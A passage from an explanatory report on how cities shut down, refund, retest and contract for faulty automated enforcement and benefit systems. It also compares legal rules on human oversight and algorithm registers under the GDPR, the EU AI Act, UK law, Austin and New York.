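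The shutdown protected future drivers much better than those already ticketed. The sheriff said that people with tickets still had to pay, and advised those who had paid to ask their own lawyers. The Miami Herald (2025) reported that her office said it had no legal say over payments for the median tickets, because BusPatrol had collected the money. A judge dismissed 5,400 contested violations, but an audit later found that nobody had told the drivers.

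The programme restarted on 4 May 2026, after the state had changed the law so that the school district holds the hearings. Deputies now compare each video with a questionnaire. Drivers received only warnings for the first 14 days. Such a period can serve as a retest if somebody checks the warnings. At the earlier pace of 407 paid violations a day, two weeks would produce about 5,700 warnings, and a random sample of 860 would measure an error rate near 10% to within two percentage points. The Miami Herald does not mention such a check.

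### Keeping the work going

When a city switches a system off, the work still has to be done. Traffic signals have a fallback plan, and other systems need one too. For camera fines, sending officers to the busiest streets may be enough. In England, National Highways arranged extra patrols and used its existing CCTV while the speed cameras were out of use.

Plan checks are harder to replace. Suppose examiners receive 100 plans a week and need four hours for each with the software but eight without it. A city that has cut its staff to 400 hours a week can finish only 50 plans a week when the software is off. After four weeks, 200 applicants who would otherwise have had an answer are still waiting. Managers who foresee this backlog will be reluctant to stop a faulty system, so whether the stopping rules are realistic depends partly on staffing. The city can budget for overtime or temporary examiners,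 and have its examiners do a few full reviews each week to keep up the skill.

If a city switches off a system that chooses whom to inspect, it might return to the old selection method or select at random. Both methods can lead to errors, but random selection doesn't depend on the faulty scores, and it produces data the city can use to test the repaired model.

### Refunds

A city should use its own records to find and refund people who were wrongly fined, because most of them don't know about the mistake. Philadelphia wrote to the owners and returned the money through the original payment method. Alexandria refunds paid tickets automatically. In Colorado Springs, about 700 drivers had paid double, and the police said each would receive a cheque for $40.

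Returning the fine may not be enough, because the driver may also have paid late fees or towing costs, or received points on a licence. In England, the government promised to remove wrongly applied points and to remedy wrong prosecutions. Transport Focus (2025), the independent watchdog for road and rail users, said that the people affected should be told quickly and that redress should be simple to claim.

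Faults can also lead a city to cancel correct fines. English police forces dropped all cases in progress from the affected cameras, including tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, whether or not the fault had played a part. This protected innocent drivers and was quicker than sorting the cases, but it also let off many who had been speeding. Better records would let cities separate the two groups sooner.

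### Testing before the restart

The city should first run the repaired system on the cases that went wrong, to check whether the supplier has fixed the known fault. The repair may have caused a new fault, so the city should then do a shadow run on new cases, followed by a random audit. If 300 cases of the kind that used to fail contain no errors, the remaining error rate for that kind is probably below 1%. The audit should include cases the system did not flag, since a supplier can easily reduce wrong flags by making the system miss more offences. Auto Express reports that the English cameras had a programmed delay of about 17 seconds after the speed limit changed, which may have let some speeding drivers escape.

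Those cameras never passed their retest. In December 2025, the government announced that it had agreed on a solution. Joint testing by National Highways and the Home Office then found another possible fault. National Highways estimated that the circumstances that could cause it had at most a 0.1% chance of occurring, and there was no evidence that it had affected any driver. The Home Office still revoked the system's type approval, which makes it easier to use camera data as evidence in court, according to Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026).

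Ministers said they would not accept even a hypothetical risk of wrong prosecutions. Few city systems could meet that standard, and switching off speed cameras that fall short of it also means losing their help in preventing crashes. But if 0.1% of activations were wrong, six million activations would include 6,000 wrong ones, more than the original fault caused. A city should decide before the retest what error rate it will accept, and compare the harm from the remaining errors with the harm from leaving the system off.

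### What the contract has to secure

A city can do little to detect a system's decline or switch it off if the supplier holds the records and controls the switch. Experts consulted for the NIST report complained of poor visibility into other companies' systems and difficulty keeping up with suppliers' rapid releases. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* advises including logging and drift detection in the specifications, which for a city means doing so before it signs the contract.

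**Logs.** For every flag, the supplier should record the time, place, confidence score, software version, settings in force and reviewer's decision. Without the version number, a city can't find all the cases that a faulty update affected.

The city needs direct access to the original images or files, including those from cases the supplier rejected, and must be able to keep them until the period for appeals and audits is over. New York's speed-camera contractor deleted rejected events so soon that auditors could check only a few weeks of them.

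The supplier should describe each update in advance, including changes to maps, codes and prices, and install it only after the city has tested it. The city should be able to refuse an update or return to the previous version. In Colorado Springs, comparing a hundred test cases from every type of location before and after the update would probably have exposed the doubled fines on the first day. Alexandria now plans to apply the same idea to its own settings by requiring written confirmation of schedule changes and independent verification.

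The contract should let the city switch off any camera, or stop using the system for any type of offence, immediately and without a penalty. It should also settle who pays for refunds and who contacts the drivers. Nobody seems to have settled either question in Miami-Dade. Under the new arrangement there, BusPatrol receives $65 from each $225 ticket, so at 407 tickets a day a shutdown would cost it about $26,000 a day. A fixed fee would remove that reason to resist a shutdown.

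A city also needs a way to end the contract. National Highways bought its cameras on the condition that they kept their official approval, and when they lost it, the agency moved to end the contract. A city could similarly tie its contract to its own audit results, for instance by reserving the right to leave if the error rate stays above an agreed limit for three months.

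## What does the law require of human oversight, and do cities comply?

The main laws on automated decisions require a city to give someone the knowledge and power to overrule the system, but they do not require it to prove how many mistakes that person catches. In the earlier example of 10,000 flags, reviewers who caught 10% of the wrong flags let 900 wrong fines through, and those who caught 60% let 400 through. A city with either group could say it had obeyed the law, as long as the reviewers had proper training and authority.

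Some of the stricter rules have no effect yet. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI until at least December 2027, and New York City has announced little progress on an oversight office that was due in June 2026.

### When EU law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Parking fines and benefit refusals have legal effects. Traffic signal timing falls outside the article because it involves no decision about an identifiable person.

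A public body may still automate such a decision if a law authorises it and protects the people concerned. The Netherlands has a law of this kind for public tasks, but it excludes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The law could therefore cover an automatic parking fine but not a risk score for welfare applicants.

Article 22 also does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, which represents the capital's boroughs, says European regulators' guidelines require more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The report also lists safeguards that an Austrian court took into account in 2025, including training advisers to make their own assessment, checking results routinely, keeping records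 and discussing the outcome with the person concerned. Poland's employment service, where advisers had little training and some managers discouraged overrides, would probably have failed this test. But a city could adopt all these safeguards and still not know how often its advisers correct a wrong score.

The Court of Justice of the EU extended Article 22 to some scores in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, rates people's creditworthiness for banks. After a bank turned down a loan applicant, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA refused to give details, arguing that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, since the bank doesn't know how the score works.

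A city that buys risk scores therefore can't rely on a clerk's signature if the clerk nearly always follows the score. The court did not say what rate of agreement is too high, and that rate alone is a poor guide, because even a perfect reviewer will rarely disagree with an accurate system.

### What the AI Act adds, and for which systems

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 mainly concerns their design. As Shoosmiths summarises it, overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, including cities, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor each system, suspend it if they find a serious risk, and keep any logs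 they control for at least six months.

Whether these duties apply depends on what the system is for, not on how often it is wrong.

| City system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of welfare applications | Probably | The Act lists systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits |
| Adaptive traffic signals | Only if the software is a safety component | The Act lists safety components in the management of road traffic |
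| Parking and bus-lane cameras | Probably not | The law enforcement category concerns criminal offences |
| Checks of building plans | Probably not | No listed use covers them |
| Ranking restaurants for inspection | Probably not | No listed use covers it |

For traffic signals, the answer depends on what happens when the software fails. Surtrac chooses green times within limits that a separate controller enforces, and the conflict monitor works without Surtrac. A supplier could therefore argue that a failure would cause queues rather than collisions. This argument would not work for software that decides when pedestrians have finished crossing.

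Cities have less room to argue that welfare systems fall outside the Act's high-risk duties. The Act exempts some software that only prepares a human decision, but not if it profiles people, as Amsterdam's Smart Check did. A city could still claim that choosing whom to investigate is different from evaluating eligibility, and no court has settled this. Dutch parking fines appear to fall outside the high-risk duties, even though the Dutch regulator estimates that more than one in ten is wrong.

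None of these high-risk duties applies to cities yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. The GDPR already applies to all these systems.

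### The UK now allows more automation

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify what does or does not count as meaningful. Shoosmiths, which describes the law at 1 January 2026, expected the change to take effect early that year, and commencement regulations appear to have brought it into force on 5 February.

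A public body can now make solely automated decisions for a public task without the person's consent or a specific law authorising them. The old restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Data protection law would therefore allow a London borough to let software issue ordinary parking fines. But if the software also checks disabled drivers' permits, it may be processing health data, and the old restrictions would then apply to those decisions.

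The borough would still have to tell drivers about the automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Shoosmiths points out that the old law gave councils a reason to involve a person before the decision, and that this reason has largely gone. If reviewers check fines only on request, they will never see the wrong ones that nobody contests.

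The meaning of human intervention is also unclear. A driver may be entitled to have a person decide the case afresh, or it may be enough for someone to check the data and run the software again. Rechecking the data would help a driver whose plate the city had stored incorrectly, but not one who was unloading a van.

The government's advice is more cautious than the new law. Its *AI Playbook*, a voluntary guide last updated in February 2025, recommends a human in the loop wherever AI is used "in situations of high impact or risk". A council that automated its benefit decisions might comply with the law while ignoring this advice.

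### What Austin promised

Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20250424-055* (2025) directs the city manager to establish a policy that pairs every use of AI with "a process for human review and oversight". This does not require a person to review every AI output, and a monthly check of a random sample could satisfy the wording. The resolution is stricter about police reports, fire reports, and employment and policing decisions, which must not be based on AI alone.

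The resolution also calls for metrics of how well each system performs, regular monitoring and an annual audit with a public report. If a tool shows discriminatory bias, the city should suspend it until it is fixed. These are instructions to prepare rules. *Austin wants to improve its AI policies — and protections* (Moreno-Lozano, 2025) described the vote as ordering a study of the safeguards the city needs.

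The council wanted an update by 7 October 2025, but the staff reply, *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055* (Laake, 2025), is dated 23 December. Six of its 14 pages cover the electricity and water that data centres use, and less than one covers performance metrics, monitoring and audits. Staff promise to create a registry of the city's AI systems, update its policies, and research suitable metrics and monitoring tools. The reply contains no error rate for any system, including the software that checks building plans.

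Staff also write that complying with a new Texas law, House Bill 149, will fulfil most of the resolution. This is hard to reconcile with their own summary, in which the law bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring by government, and requires public bodies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The summary mentions human review only for medical records, and it mentions no accuracy metrics or annual audits for cities.

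The two texts also define discrimination differently. Under the state law, unequal results alone do not prove intent to discriminate. The council's resolution covers systems that systematically produce unfair results for protected groups, regardless of intent. If a benefits tool wrongly rejected women twice as often as men because of a flaw in its training data, the city might have to suspend it under the resolution but could still comply with the state law.

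### What New York's agencies report

New York's Local Law 35 requires disclosure rather than review. City agencies must describe their algorithmic tools each year. The city's *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report* includes details such as each tool's purpose, its datasets and the role of vendors. Agencies must report a tool if it uses AI or a similar form of data analysis, helps to make decisions, and materially affects the public.

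*Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (NYC Office of Technology and Innovation, 2026) covers 58 agencies for 2025. Of these, 19 reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 the year before. The other 39, including the buildings and finance departments, reported none. The transport department, which runs red-light and speed cameras, reported one tool. The MTA, which runs the bus cameras, is a state authority and does not appear in the report, so residents cannot learn from it how the bus cameras work.

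Some of the 39 agencies may have no such tools. But agencies certify their own reports, and in October 2024 the technology office could not independently verify every one, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). The city council considers compliance inconsistent, Government Technology reports.

### The state comptroller's follow-up audit

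In 2023, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how New York City had governed AI between January 2019 and November 2022. The audit covered the police, education and buildings departments and the children's services agency. The city had employed an officer to oversee algorithms, but the mayor abolished the post in 2022 when he merged several technology offices, City & State (2023) reported. The audit recommended adopting a unified framework for AI, finding the gaps in existing policies, and introducing policies to close them.

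The follow-up audit of 27 August 2026 found that the city had "partially implemented" all three, according to Smart Cities Dive. By April 2026 the city had written definitions of AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to develop a process for assessing risks. Disagreement about what counts as AI continued despite the definitions.

In a statement quoted in City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), DiNapoli said New York City still has no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for public concerns. Agencies decide what to report, and risk assessments are done on a "consultative or voluntary basis", so an agency with a risky tool can skip the assessment.

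The audit also found that the technology office had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for ensuring data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias. Without these measures, which are the most likely to reveal wrong decisions, the city can say that a tool exists and what it is for, but it has no common method for measuring how often the tool is wrong or whether its errors fall mainly on one group.

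In reply, the technology office pointed to the record number of tools in its latest Local Law 35 report. The increase may mean that agencies are reporting more honestly or using more AI, and the city can't tell which without a complete inventory.

Three bills that the city council passed unanimously in November 2025, together called the GUARD Act, could close some of these gaps. They are at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own algorithms, according to City & State (2025). One bill creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess tools before agencies use them and handle complaints. Another requires citywide standards for fairness testing and independent evaluation, and the third requires the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed, according to the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other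 AI Initiatives* (2025).

The technology office had objected to the first bill in 2024, warning that a new office could dismantle existing reporting and risk assessment work and take over duties of the city's human rights commission, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024). Two years later, the follow-up audit found that this risk assessment process was still in development. The new office has six positions in the city budget, but City & State found no further announcements about its work or plans.

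### Must a city show that its reviewers catch errors?

| Rule | What it requires of people | What it requires a city or supplier to measure |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision | No specific measure |
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | Competence, training, authority and support | Supplier states the system's accuracy; city monitors its operation |
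| UK rules | Meaningful involvement, or human intervention on request | No specific measure |
| Austin's resolution | A process for human review and oversight | Performance metrics and annual audits, still in preparation |
| New York's Local Law 35 | No reviewer | No measure; agencies describe their tools |
| New York's GUARD Act | An office that assesses tools | Fairness tests and independent evaluation, once standards exist |

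None of these rules explicitly requires a city to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. The AI Act comes closest to combining the two approaches, but it requires suppliers to state the accuracy of the system, which is a poor guide to the accuracy of decisions after a tired officer has reviewed them.

Regulators have sometimes accepted the presence of a person as enough. In 2023, the UK's data protection regulator looked at how councils used algorithms to allocate benefits and housing. Shoosmiths reports that it raised no concerns, largely because it found no decisions made without human involvement. That finding does not show whether the people involved corrected any errors.

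The law firm Shoosmiths infers from the GDPR's general duty of accountability that organisations must train human reviewers and assess the quality of their work. It writes that a flawed review might technically satisfy Article 22 but would be unlikely to satisfy this broader duty. A council could meet the duty by planting cases with known errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch. This is only the firm's interpretation, and no court appears to have ordered a council to run such a test.

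The EDPS also judges oversight by its results, calling it "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. By that standard, a city with no data on its reviewers' mistakes can't claim effective oversight. But the EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation, so a driver could not win a case on this definition alone.

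English law already requires public bodies to have something close to evidence that a system does not discriminate. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The manufacturer had kept details of the system confidential, so the police could not test it for bias. The court accepted that the company might have understandable commercial reasons, but held that the police had not met their own duty under equality law and could not pass it on to the supplier. A council that buys a benefits or parking system has the same duty. The ruling concerns bias between groups, though, so it does not address a system that works equally badly for every group.

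### A reviewer or a measured error rate?

Laws that require a human reviewer have practical advantages. A city can comply before it has collected any data, and a court can easily check whether someone looked at a case. The reviewer can also consider circumstances that the system's designers did not foresee. A person who is wrongly fined needs someone to correct the fine, even if the system's average error rate is only 1%. Discretionary decisions may have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy.

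The main objection to human oversight is that people often fail to catch mistakes, which is why Green wants evidence that it works before a government relies on it. A law that requires accuracy to be measured would expose weak reviewers and weak systems, and could also reveal missed cases. But the law has to specify what to measure. If it only demanded "95% accuracy", the Dutch scan cars would pass easily, because in the regulator's example more than 99% of their scans lead to the right result. A limit on the share of fines that are wrong would be much harder to meet.

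Measuring the error rate also takes proportionally more staff time in small cities. Suppose about 10% of a city's fines are wrong, the city wants to estimate that rate to within three percentage points, and each check takes three minutes.

| | Small city | Large city |
|---|---|---|
| Fines a year | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Fines to check | about 360 | about 380 |
| Hours of checking | 18 | 19 |
| Checking time per fine issued | 13 seconds | about a hundredth of a second |

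The time needed to review every fine, by contrast, rises with the number of fines. At 30 seconds each, the review takes the small city 42 hours a year and the large one almost 42,000. A small city could therefore do both, but it may have nobody who can draw the sample and interpret the result. It would also have to repeat the work for each system, and measuring missed cases would take far longer.

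Small cities could share the work of checking. If ten of them use the same software and each checks 38 fines, together they can estimate their average error rate to within about three percentage points. Each city's own rate would still be uncertain by almost ten points, so a faulty map in one town could go unnoticed. Shared tests are better suited to checking the software than to checking local maps, permits and calendars.

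A duty to measure also needs someone to enforce it. New York City has had such a duty for hiring software since 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers who use such software to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the result, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, but they don't measure how often it makes the wrong choice.

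State auditors examined how the city had enforced this law up to June 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the companies they reviewed, according to Hoodline (2026). Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. The auditors urged the city to investigate on its own initiative. A law on accuracy in city systems would have the same weakness if officials waited for residents to report errors.

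### What public algorithm registers reveal

Registers are the least demanding of these legal tools, but outsiders can learn things from them that they could not learn otherwise. In New York's report, the children's services agency says it conducts about 50,000 investigations a year and can give about 3,000 of them an extra quality review. A model picks the cases in which a child seems most likely to suffer severe harm. According to the entry, the reviewers and investigators do not see the scores, which should limit automation bias. The agency also reports that it retrained the model to deal with drift, caused partly by policy changes.

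The same entry gives the size of the test set, 205,241 past cases, but not the result, so a reader can't tell how many of the children who later suffered severe harm the model had ranked among the highest. Another entry describes a model that helps decide which families may receive one of 100 housing vouchers, but gives no error rate. For 2025, the technology office added a field for each tool's autonomy, with labels such as "informative" and "supervised". These labels describe a person's intended role but don't show whether that person ever disagrees with the tool.

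Dutch registers have similar limits. The one that de Troya and colleagues studied lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The entry for the city's welfare tool lists the datasets and the laws that the software applies, describes the caseworker's role and how to complain, and states that the city has carried out impact assessments. A resident can learn from this where to object, but the entry leaves out some of the ways the tool could fail.

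It is also unclear who should read these entries. De Troya and colleagues cite auditors and researchers who found registers either too thin to be useful or too technical for most residents. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors could not tell whom the city's register was meant to inform. Some critics would instead write the entries for watchdogs and ombudsmen, who have the expertise to question a city on a resident's behalf. Registers may also help the city itself, because staff who fill in an entry have to find out which systems they run and who is responsible for them.

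In the UK, central government must publish records of its algorithms under a national standard, but councils do not yet have to. The law firm Shoosmiths doubts that these records are always enough to meet a public body's wider duty to explain its decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, public authorities will have to register their high-risk systems in official databases. This requirement should cover welfare scoring but probably not parking cameras.

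Even a compulsory register can't show which systems are missing from it. The Dutch regulator could identify unregistered scan cars because it had already asked cities whether they used them. New York's auditors had no complete list of the city's AI tools to compare with the agencies' reports.
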